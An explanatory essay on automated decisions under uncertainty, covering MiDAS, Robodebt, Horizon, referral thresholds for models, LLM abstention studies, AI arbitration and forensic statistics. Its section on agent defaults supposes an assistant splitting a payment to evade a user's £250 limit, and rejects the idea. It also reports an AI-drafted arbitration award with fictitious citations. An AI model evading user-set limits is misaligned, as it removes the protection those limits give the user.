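The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. Involving a person offered limited protection, partly because staff could apply the same rules as the software. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier, smaller review and represents 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades'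 *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most reversals, the agency found that it had overpaid the claimant but that the claimant had not intended fraud. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. The review's default was to reverse such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many were slow to do. Some of these claimants may have worked in weeks for which they claimed benefits. The reversal rates therefore measure how many findings the agency could not support once it had to prove them, and the share of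 claimants who were innocent may be lower. Even so, a finding of fraud should not stand if the accuser can't support it.

The agency ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on conflicts that a computer identifies. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2023.

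Defaults also matter while a dispute is still open. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 from Michigan's unemployment agency in December 2014 and challenged it on time. The agency took his tax refund the following June anyway, and only in September did it accept that he owed nothing. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people in his position could sue the state for damages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection. A marketplace can follow the same principle by holding the disputed payment until it decides the case.

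### The presumption that computers work

English law has given computer records an advantage of this kind. Courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 statute required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and the presumption applied instead. The presumption is practical because without it a shop might need an engineer to vouch for every till receipt.

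Making the accused disprove a system's output worked very badly in the prosecutions over Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and courts convicted hundreds of branch operators of theft, fraud or false accounting. A defendant who blamed the software needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of these convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

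The presumption was one of several causes. Many defendants pleaded guilty, often under pressure, and the Post Office failed to disclose problems it knew about. The presumption made this failure to disclose more damaging, because a court that heard of no faults could assume there were none. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the rule for criminal cases. It suggested exempting routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings, from the change. This would keep the presumption's practical benefit where faults are less of a concern.

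An adjudicator can get much the same result with a burden of production. Anyone who relies on a computer record should benefit from a presumption that the record is right only after disclosing its known faults, error logs and test results. A marketplace should apply this rule to itself too. If a buyer challenges the refund model, the marketplace should have to produce the calibration data, because it has that data.

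### Defaults for agents

An agent that is unsure what to do can ask, wait or do nothing, and each can leave the user worse off. Suppose an assistant puts the probability that a woman wants a subscription cancelled at 0.7. Cancelling it wrongly would lose her a £30 discount, and keeping it wrongly would cost her £20 for another month. The expected cost is £9 (0.3 × £30) for cancelling and £14 (0.7 × £20) for doing nothing. If interrupting her is as bad for her as losing £2 and she always answers in time, asking is best.

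But she may not answer. If the assistant does nothing without a reply, asking beats cancelling immediately only if she answers in time in more than half of cases. If she has told it in advance to use its best judgement when she is unavailable, it will cancel after an unanswered question, and asking is worthwhile as long as she answers more than about 22% of the time. Users should therefore decide in advance what an agent does if they don't reply. An agent that took an unread message as permission without that instruction would repeat MiDAS's mistake.

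Waiting does little harm until something changes. If the subscription renews on Friday, the assistant can ask her on Monday and remind her on Wednesday. If it is still waiting when the subscription renews, she pays for another month, just as she would if it had done nothing.

Doing nothing can be the more harmful default, though people notice a harmful action more readily than a harmful omission. Suppose the woman's home insurance ends at midnight, and the probability that she wants to renew it is 0.6. She can cancel a renewal within two weeks, so an unwanted one costs her only £10 of trouble. Being uninsured when she wanted cover has an expected cost of, say, £200. The expected cost of renewing is therefore 0.4 × £10, or £4, and the expected cost of letting the policy lapse is 0.6 × £200, or £120. If the designer records only the renewals that users complain about, the agent will seem to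 improve as it renews less often.

This calculation applies when the agent has permission to act but is unsure what the user wants. If a rule forbids the action, the agent should not break the rule just because doing so would very likely help. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

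Suppose the woman has limited the assistant to payments of £250, and the insurance costs £300. The assistant could get around the limit by paying in two parts, and the figures above would favour doing so. Under the draft code, it must leave the premium unpaid, even though that could be expensive on this night. If it could ignore the limit whenever it was confident, the limit would not protect her when the assistant was confident and wrong. She can reduce the risk of the premium going unpaid by setting a higher limit for insurance. The assistant can also help by telling her as soon as it sees that the premium is over the limit, while she still has time to pay it herself.

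## Decide what to do with doubtful cases

The burden of proof settles a doubtful claim without anyone finding out what happened. A marketplace can instead refer the claim to a person for a decision. Referral takes time and money, so the marketplace needs a rule for when to use it and a way to make sure that the person really decides. Some disputes may also call for something other than a complete win for one side.

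### When referral is worth its cost

Suppose that a referral costs R, an error costs E, and the reviewer is always right. Let c be the model's confidence in the better verdict, which is the probability that this verdict is correct. For a claim with a probability of 0.3, the better verdict is a refusal, and c is 0.7. An automatic verdict has an expected cost of (1 − c) × E, so it beats a referral when

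(1 − c) × E < R

Dividing by E and rearranging gives the rule for deciding a claim automatically:

c > 1 − R / E

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) that this threshold minimizes expected loss if the model is calibrated. When both mistakes are equally bad, c is never below 0.5, so a referral is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, estimates R by multiplying the time a review takes by the reviewer's hourly rate. Suppose reviewing a parcel claim costs £12, a fifth of the £60 that an error costs. The threshold is then 0.8. The table gives the total cost for each band of the parcel example, counting each error as 1 and each referral as 0.2.

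| Score | Claims | Confidence in the better verdict | Decide automatically | Refer to a faultless reviewer | Refer to a reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 0.9 | 40 | 80 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 0.6 | 120 | 60 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 35 |

If the reviewers make no mistakes, the marketplace should refer the 500 claims in the two middle bands and decide the rest itself. This cuts the total loss from the equivalent of 230 errors to 150, with 100 from referrals and 50 from the remaining errors. Referring all 1,000 claims would bring the total to 200. If the reviewers have time for only 300 claims, they should take the ones at 0.6, because referring each one reduces the loss by 0.2 of an error, compared with 0.1 for a claim at 0.3.

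When one mistake is worse than the other, the marketplace needs more than the model's confidence to decide whether to refer a claim. It has to compare the loss from a referral with the expected loss from the better verdict. Suppose a wrong refusal is a loss of 1, a wrong refund is a loss of 3, and a referral is a loss of 0.2. The model is 90% confident about two claims, giving one a 0.9 probability of being valid and the other 0.1. Refunding the first has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3, or 0.3, so the marketplace should refer it. Refusing the second has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the marketplace should refuse it automatically.

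Real reviewers also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the threshold for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger but fallible one. If the stronger model is right with probability q, the threshold is q − R / E. For a reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time, q is 0.85 and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.65, so only the claims at 0.6 are worth referring. The total loss is then 215, only 15 less than with no referrals.

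Even this saving may be an overestimate, because Shaikh assumes that the second decider is equally accurate on every case. The claims at 0.6 are hard for the model and may be hard for a person too. Referring them is worthwhile only if the reviewer gets fewer than 20% of them wrong. A reviewer who reads the same file as a well-calibrated model may not be that accurate, but one who can phone the courier has a better chance.

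The marketplace should also check whether it can buy the missing information. The courier's location record costs £5, equivalent to about 0.08 of an error, and leaves 16 errors per 100 claims at 0.6. The total is about 0.24 of an error per claim, compared with 0.35 for the fallible reviewer.

### The thresholds models already have

If a designer tells a language model to refer doubtful cases but doesn't say how doubtful they must be, the threshold is left to the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, using records of real outcomes such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, and whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic.

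Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule in similar cases. For example, 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or refer the case to a human. Its implied threshold is the accuracy at which it would refer half its cases.

| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of an error, in referrals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
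| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The last column runs the referral rule backwards. A threshold of 81%, for instance, makes sense if an error costs about five times as much as a referral. No cost ratio justifies a threshold above 100%, which implies that the model would refer more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right. (These two figures come from extending a straight line beyond the data.)

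Model size did not predict how readily a model referred cases. The larger Qwen model referred more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini referred much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. The marketplace would refer none of the 1,000 parcel claims with GPT-5-mini's threshold and all of them with GPT-5-nano's.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. When the prompts left out the accuracy figure, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used each model's referral rate to infer its estimate. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low for loans and 27 points too high for Wikipedia comments.

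The researchers tested whether instructions help by scoring two models against a threshold of 75%, which is right when an error is four times as bad as a referral. They varied whether the prompt stated this ratio and how much the model reasoned first. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and referring.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
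| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes to improve much, while GPT-5-mini gained from each. Fine-tuning Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training data, but the prompts still stated how accurate its predictions were. Qwen had learned the arithmetic but not its own accuracy. When the prompts omitted that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and got about 84% of its choices right overall but only 48% to 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio.

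Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that poor estimates were the main problem. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could complete about half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Over nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

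The models may have chosen more consistently here because every contract stated what success and failure were worth, which most prompts in *Act or Escalate?* did not. A model that isn't given a threshold may also be very willing to guess. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%.

Newer models may do better, but a designer can't tell a model's threshold from its size or maker. As with choosing which records to request, it is safer to have the model supply a calibrated probability and have ordinary software apply the rule.

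### Training a model to abstain

One reason models guess is that their tests reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews popular benchmarks and finds that most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. It proposes that each question state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer lose t / (1 − t) points. This penalty comes from the same calculation as the threshold for refunds, so answering beats abstaining only if the answer's probability of being right is above t. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a target of 0.75, for example. (The paper gives 2 points for this target, which is a slip.)

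The referral rule has the same structure. When a referral counts as 0.2 of an error, the target is 0.8 and a wrong answer loses 4 points. Compared with referring, a right answer reduces the loss by 0.2 and a wrong one increases it by 0.8, four times as much.

Earlier researchers tried to train a single model to follow whatever target the prompt set, but the model made about the same number of errors at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The training method samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whether a wrong answer lost 1 point or 9. This removes the size of the penalty, and with it most of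 the information about the target.

He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties could then destabilise training, so they also gradually shrank the scores for high targets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which a small model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%.

The model clearly responded to the target, but 81% is well short of the highest target, 90%. A marketplace should use such a target to adjust the model, and measure the accuracy that each value gives on the marketplace's own claims.

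### Act, ask or refuse

An agent can often check with the person who gave an instruction before acting or refusing. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the cost approach to the choice between acting, asking and refusing, for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible for the robot or unsafe, and the operator states how bad each response would be in each case.

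| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction has a 0.9 probability of being clear and a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. The expected loss is 2 for executing it (0.1 × 20), 3.6 for refusing (0.9 × 4) and 1.1 for asking (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2), so the robot asks. If the 0.1 were instead the probability that the task is impossible, executing would have an expected loss of only 0.3, so the robot would execute the instruction. With a single confidence threshold, the robot would respond to both instructions in the same way, because each has a 0.9 probability of being clear.

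Getting good probabilities was harder than applying the table. Derner had models classify each instruction ten times. All ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model and its settings, so the vote count was a poor measure of how doubtful a case was. Derner's final system, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, combines the votes with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

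In tests with three small models, each with and without reasoning, the system had a mean loss of 0.28 on new household instructions, compared with 0.57 for a prompt that included the table of losses and 0.83 for a plain prompt to execute, ask or refuse. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household tests and two new robot settings.

That record is less distinctive than it may seem, because across all six set-ups the plain prompt initially executed only one unsafe instruction and the prompt with the losses four. The system was also more hesitant, executing 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

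Outside the household setting, the system's advantage over simple prompts was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons, and two simpler systems fitted to the same data did about as well. Derner chose the candidate designs after seeing some test results, so the reported results may overstate how well the system works.

### Whether the reviewer really decides

Referral saves money only if the reviewer forms an independent view. If a reviewer simply approved the model's verdict on the 500 doubtful parcel claims, all 230 errors would remain and the referrals would cost as much as another 100 errors, bringing the total cost to the equivalent of 330 errors.

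A marketplace can check for this in its own records. If the model is calibrated, its better verdict is wrong for 120 of the 300 claims at 0.6 and for 60 of the 200 claims at 0.3. A faultless reviewer would therefore overturn 180 of the 500 verdicts, or 36%. If the reviewers overturn only 2%, they are deferring to the model or have no useful information that it lacks, and the referrals waste money either way.

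Human sign-off is central to the AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court. According to the Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and both parties must opt in. The Association trained it on earlier construction awards from its own cases and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

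The parties submit their documents and correct the AI's summaries of their claims. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting deficiencies. But the parties never see the draft, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

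The Association reports that early cases finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These figures don't measure whether the arbitrators exercise independent judgement, since someone who approved every draft unread would save the most time. A more useful figure would be how often arbitrators reach a different result from the draft, but a low rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators defer to them. For comparison, the Association could have arbitrators decide a sample of cases before they see the draft.

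A Canadian arbitrator's use of AI has already led a court to annul his award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a claim for about C$1.2 million in back payments from Quebec's health authority. The contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the claimants gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. The judge who annulled the award found that all the authorities behind the arbitrator's own legal reasoning were fictitious, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. This appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award because AI drafted it.

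The award may still have been right. A Quebec court can't annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and the Quebec Superior Court (2026) rejected the claimants' argument that the 90-day rule violated public policy, noting that the province's Court of Appeal had enforced a similar notice requirement. The court annulled the award because parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. According to the translated extracts in *ai ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (Sookman, 2026), the judge concluded on the balance of probabilities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

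The invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence that AI chose the outcome. The arbitrator could have made up his mind first and used AI only to write the reasons. The judgment suggests that this would still be a problem, because someone who leaves the writing to AI loses a check on their own thinking. The court quoted an earlier decision that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. The court did not ban AI drafting, though, and said that minor use, or use on a less important issue, might not justify annulment.

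Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as fake citations. The parties in Quebec might never have known if the draft had cited real cases. A marketplace with thousands of claims can measure how often reviewers overturn the model, but that rate won't show whether an arbitrator read a particular award before issuing it.

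European data protection law can treat a score as a decision in itself. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay, but a bank decides whether to lend. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

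The court relied on a finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's legal protection. On this approach, whether a bank employee signed the refusal matters less than whether the score had already determined it.

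A marketplace whose staff approve nearly every automated verdict should therefore assume that its model is deciding, although frequent agreement doesn't prove that staff are deferring to it. If 99% of the model's most confident verdicts are correct, a careful reviewer will agree with almost all of them. The rate at which staff overturn verdicts is much more informative for claims the model scores as doubtful.

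### Paying part of the claim

Some claims stay doubtful even after careful review. Casey and Niblett object to using a 50% cut-off when the probability is a prediction of what a court would decide. They consider awarding the expected value instead, so someone with an 80% chance of winning $1 million would receive $800,000. They also consider a lottery, which would give that person an 80% chance of the full amount.

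The table compares these options when the correct award is either $1 million or nothing. The error is the gap between the actual award and the correct one.

| Award | Average error if the claim is true | Average error if it is untrue | Expected error | Expected squared error (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing: $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $200,000 | 0.20 |
| Proportional: $800,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $320,000 | 0.16 |
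| Lottery: 80% chance of $1 million | $200,000 | $800,000 | $320,000 | 0.32 |

An all-or-nothing award minimizes expected error, but a proportional award minimizes squared error. Under expected error, a $1 million mistake is twice as bad as a $500,000 one, while under squared error it is four times as bad. Squared error suits an injured person who could absorb a moderate loss but not the loss of everything. An insurer that pays thousands of claims has little reason to count large errors so heavily.

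Like making Blue Bus pay 80% of every loss, proportional refunds for parcels get the total right but the individual payments wrong. If the marketplace paid each buyer £60 times the probability that their claim was true, it would pay £36,600, the amount due on the 610 true claims. But its overpayments and underpayments would add up to £19,080, compared with £13,800 if it gave full refunds for claims above 0.5 and nothing for the rest. A dishonest buyer could also collect £6 for a claim with a probability of 0.1, and might file one for every parcel. The marketplace has little to gain from proportional refunds, because few people need protection from a £60 error.

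Dividing the payment makes more sense when somebody clearly owes the money but nobody can tell who. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered claims by women who said the drug DES, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, had given them cancer and other illnesses years later. About 200 companies had sold DES, and many of the women could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken.

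If a woman sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, the court allowed her to recover from each in proportion to its share. A company could avoid paying by proving that it could not have made the pills. If the market shares are accurate and every company's pills were equally dangerous, then over many such cases each company should pay for roughly the harm it caused.

Market share is a base rate, like the Blue Bus company's share of the town's buses, but the court used it to divide the bill among companies that had all sold the drug. When one of the three couriers who handled a parcel has lost it, a marketplace could similarly give the buyer the full £60 and split the cost among the couriers according to their past rates of loss. Like the asbestos rule, this approach doesn't suit a dispute with a seller who may have done nothing wrong.

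### Lotteries and triage

A lottery has the same expected error as a proportional award but twice the expected squared error. It also makes the result depend on a draw unrelated to the dispute. A lottery is better used to choose which claims to review when there are too few reviewers for a group of equally doubtful claims, because each claim then has the same chance of a review.

Casey and Niblett also discuss triage, in which software decides the easy cases and people decide the rest. This reduces the jump in a buyer's chance of winning at a cut-off. If a reviewer who makes no mistakes decides every claim between 0.2 and 0.8, a buyer at 0.79 has a 79% chance of winning and one at 0.81 is certain to win. The jump is 21 points, compared with 100 at a single cut-off.

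Triage also helps when a model predicts what courts would decide, because judges still decide the cases on which they are likely to disagree. But if judges stop seeing the easy cases, the model gets no new decisions on them and will keep predicting the old outcomes after judges have changed their minds. A random share of easy cases should therefore still go to judges.

### A third verdict

Scottish criminal courts long had a third verdict, "not proven", which acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did. Supporters saw it as a safeguard against wrongful convictions. Critics objected that nobody could explain how the two acquittals differed, and that "not proven" left innocent people under suspicion and victims without a clear answer.

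The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in September 2025. The same law raised the jury majority needed to convict from more than half to two-thirds, which gives the accused some protection in a way that is easier to explain.

A middle verdict such as "not proven" is useful only if it has its own consequences, because the marketplace still has to decide who keeps the £60. For a claim at 0.3, it could refuse the refund, keep the refusal off the buyer's fraud record and promise to reopen the case if the courier finds the parcel. If the courier is still searching, it could hold the money for another week. If the consequences are the same as for an ordinary refusal, the marketplace could just refuse the refund and tell the buyer it was unsure.

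## Tell people the verdict and how sure it is

When a marketplace refuses a refund claim that it gives a 0.3 probability of being true, it can tell the buyer only that she gets no refund, or it can add that about 30 in 100 claims like hers turn out to be true. The verdict alone is simpler and sounds more final. Adding the probability helps her decide whether to appeal, but only if she understands it.

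### Verdicts as statements about the past

Charles Nesson, who devised the Prisoners case, argued in 1985 that the public accepts a verdict as a statement of what happened, not of how probable it was. This lets courts send the message that people will be penalized if they do wrong. If courts announced verdicts as bets on the evidence, the message would be that people will be penalized if the evidence against them is strong enough, and someone good at hiding evidence would have less to fear.

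Nesson (1986), in *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus*, restates the argument that a court needs a conclusion about the event itself, because it applies rules of the form "given that this happened, these results follow". When witnesses disagree about a crash, a jury can get from "the defendant probably caused it" to "the defendant caused it". A jury can't take that step from the ownership figures in the Blue Bus case, because they describe all accidents involving unidentified buses rather than this particular one.

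Nesson's main example is John Lilley, whose job in Vietnam was to empty drums of Agent Orange, a defoliant containing dioxin, into aircraft tanks. He died of leukaemia in 1976. A doctor was ready to testify that dioxin had caused the leukaemia, based on Lilley's exposure, the timing of his symptoms, and studies of animals and industrial accidents. Jack Weinstein, the judge who later sentenced Charles Shonubi, dismissed the case because no acceptable study of Vietnam veterans had found a causal link. Nesson thinks a jury should have been free to rely on the doctor. Doctors have to treat patients before the science is settled, and people accept their diagnoses as conclusions about what happened.

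But people can find a diagnosis easier to accept than a statistic even when it is no more accurate. They might also accept the verdicts of an adjudicator that is often wrong, as long as nobody tells them how often. Nesson's argument therefore supports giving a clear verdict, but it is a poor reason for a marketplace to hide its doubt from the people the verdict affects.

The argument is even weaker for refusals. With a threshold of 0.75, the marketplace refuses the 300 claims that score 0.6, although 180 of them are true. If it told these buyers that their parcels had arrived, it would be wrong about most of them. It can truthfully tell them only that they did not prove their claims to the required standard.

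### What the losing party needs to know

Laudan (2016), in *'Not Guilty'*, makes a similar complaint about acquittals. Neighbours can't tell from a "not guilty" verdict whether the accused probably committed the crime, so the verdict does little for an innocent person's reputation. Laudan wants three verdicts: guilty, not proven and innocent. (He credits this system to Scotland, but the third Scottish verdict was "not guilty", and lawyers disagreed about whether it declared the accused innocent.) A marketplace has a smaller version of this problem. With a threshold of 0.5, it refuses 300 of the 1,000 parcel claims, and 70 of those buyers are telling the truth about a missing parcel. A notice that treats all the refused buyers as liars insults those 70, who have already lost their money.

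The losing party also needs to know the probability, as well as the verdict, to work out what new evidence would change the result. Suppose two buyers lose under a threshold of 0.5, one with a claim whose probability is 0.3 and the other with a claim at 0.1. The first needs new evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.3 to win, and the second needs a ratio above 9. On the figures used earlier, a courier's record showing that the driver never stopped at the address has a ratio of 8. It would raise the first claim to 0.77 but the second to only 0.47. So the first buyer should try to get the record, while the second would need other evidence as well.

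Candour has drawbacks too. Exact scores help dishonest buyers learn which stories work, and Tribe feared that numbers would make judging seem mechanical. A marketplace can limit the first problem by giving a rounded figure and by suggesting evidence that a buyer can't easily invent, such as the courier's records. It can also tell only the buyer and the seller how close the decision was, because staff who later see the buyer's account need to know only that the marketplace refused the claim.

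### Four facts that readers run together

A notice can contain the verdict, the standard of proof, the probability and an account of how complete the evidence is. The table shows all four for the claim at 0.3.

| Part of the notice | What is true | How a reader may take it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The buyer gets no refund | The parcel arrived, or the buyer lied |
| Standard | A claim must be more likely true than not | The buyer needed near-certain proof |
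| Probability | About 30 in 100 such claims are true | About 30% of her story is true |
| Completeness | The courier has not sent its location record | The marketplace checked everything |

The jurors in Simon and Mahan's survey made the second mistake when they put "more likely than not" at 77% on average. The last two rows resemble misreadings reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which included hour-long interviews with eight Americans who used AI chatbots. When shown an answer with a confidence percentage, some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had "double-checked" its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

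Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but the readings have very different consequences. A buyer who thinks "70% confident" means someone has already checked with the courier has no reason to ask whether anyone did, and the missing record might win her case.

### A rare match and an innocent person

In DNA cases, the prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability that an innocent person would match with the probability that a person who matches is innocent.

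The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unconnected people would match by coincidence. If the probability that he was the source was 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%. This is like having 100 equally likely suspects, one of whom left the blood. That person would match, and so would about 5 of the other 99, so only one of the roughly 6 people who match is the source. Treating the 5% as the probability that the blood came from someone else would wrongly give a 95% probability that it came from the defendant, because it ignores the 1% starting probability.

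A defence lawyer can make the opposite mistake by calling the match worthless because about 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match by coincidence. The match raises the probability that the defendant is the source from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. That is far too low to convict him, but it is twenty times what it was, and other evidence could raise it further.

Janet and Malcolm Collins were convicted of a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles partly because of this confusion. A mathematician testified that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of sharing the robbers' features, which included a beard, a blonde ponytail and a yellow convertible. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968 because the individual probabilities had no reliable source and the calculation wrongly treated the features as independent. Even if the figure had been right, it would not have been the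 probability that the couple were innocent. If the probability of their guilt had been 1 in 6 million before the match, it would have been only about two in three afterwards.

A refund notice would contain the same fallacy if it read, "Only 14% of missing parcels have a delivery scan, so there is an 86% chance that yours arrived." The courier in the earlier example mistakenly scans 14% of missing parcels as delivered and correctly scans 85% of those that arrive. If 90 of every 100 claims against a careless seller are true, about 13 of the 90 missing parcels will have a delivery scan, and so will 8 or 9 of the 10 that arrived. The probability that a scanned parcel arrived is therefore about 40%, and the buyer should win at a threshold of 0.5.

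### Ratios and words in forensic reports

Forensic scientists have tried to prevent the fallacy by reporting only a likelihood ratio. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains that the judge or jury should then multiply that ratio by the odds they had already reached on the other evidence. A ratio of 100 turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of about 1 to 1. European forensic institutes and Britain's Royal Statistical Society both recommend likelihood ratios.

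Most people don't multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio an expert gives them. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers and compared the ratio that experts presented with the ratio implied by how far people changed their minds. When the expert's ratio was a million, the median implied ratio was often below ten. A ratio of a million should move someone from odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 1,000 to 1, but a ratio of ten would move them only to 1 to 100.

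Some of this caution is sensible. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every thousand tests of innocent people, a reported match can't have a likelihood ratio much above a thousand, however rare the DNA profile is. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested this by asking 541 Americans who had read about an invented sexual assault how likely a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was. They used those answers to calculate how much weight the evidence deserved, and found that participants gave DNA evidence about the right weight but shoeprints too little.

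Many laboratories replace the ratio with words. On one British scale, a ratio between 1 and 10 is "weak or limited" support, between 10 and 100 is "moderate", and between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong". Morrison and colleagues quote an earlier review, which found that people interpret such phrases very differently but rank them in roughly the right order. People also often read "weak support" for a claim as evidence against it.

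The table combines three experiments from the review, so the percentages are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Format | Read weak support as evidence against | Gave an answer that fits the prosecutor's fallacy | Accepted a written version of the fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio as a number | 13% | 8% | 86% |
| Chance of a random match | not tested | 2% | 78% |
| Words only | 64% | not tested | 26% |
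| Words with the whole scale | 32% | not tested | not tested |

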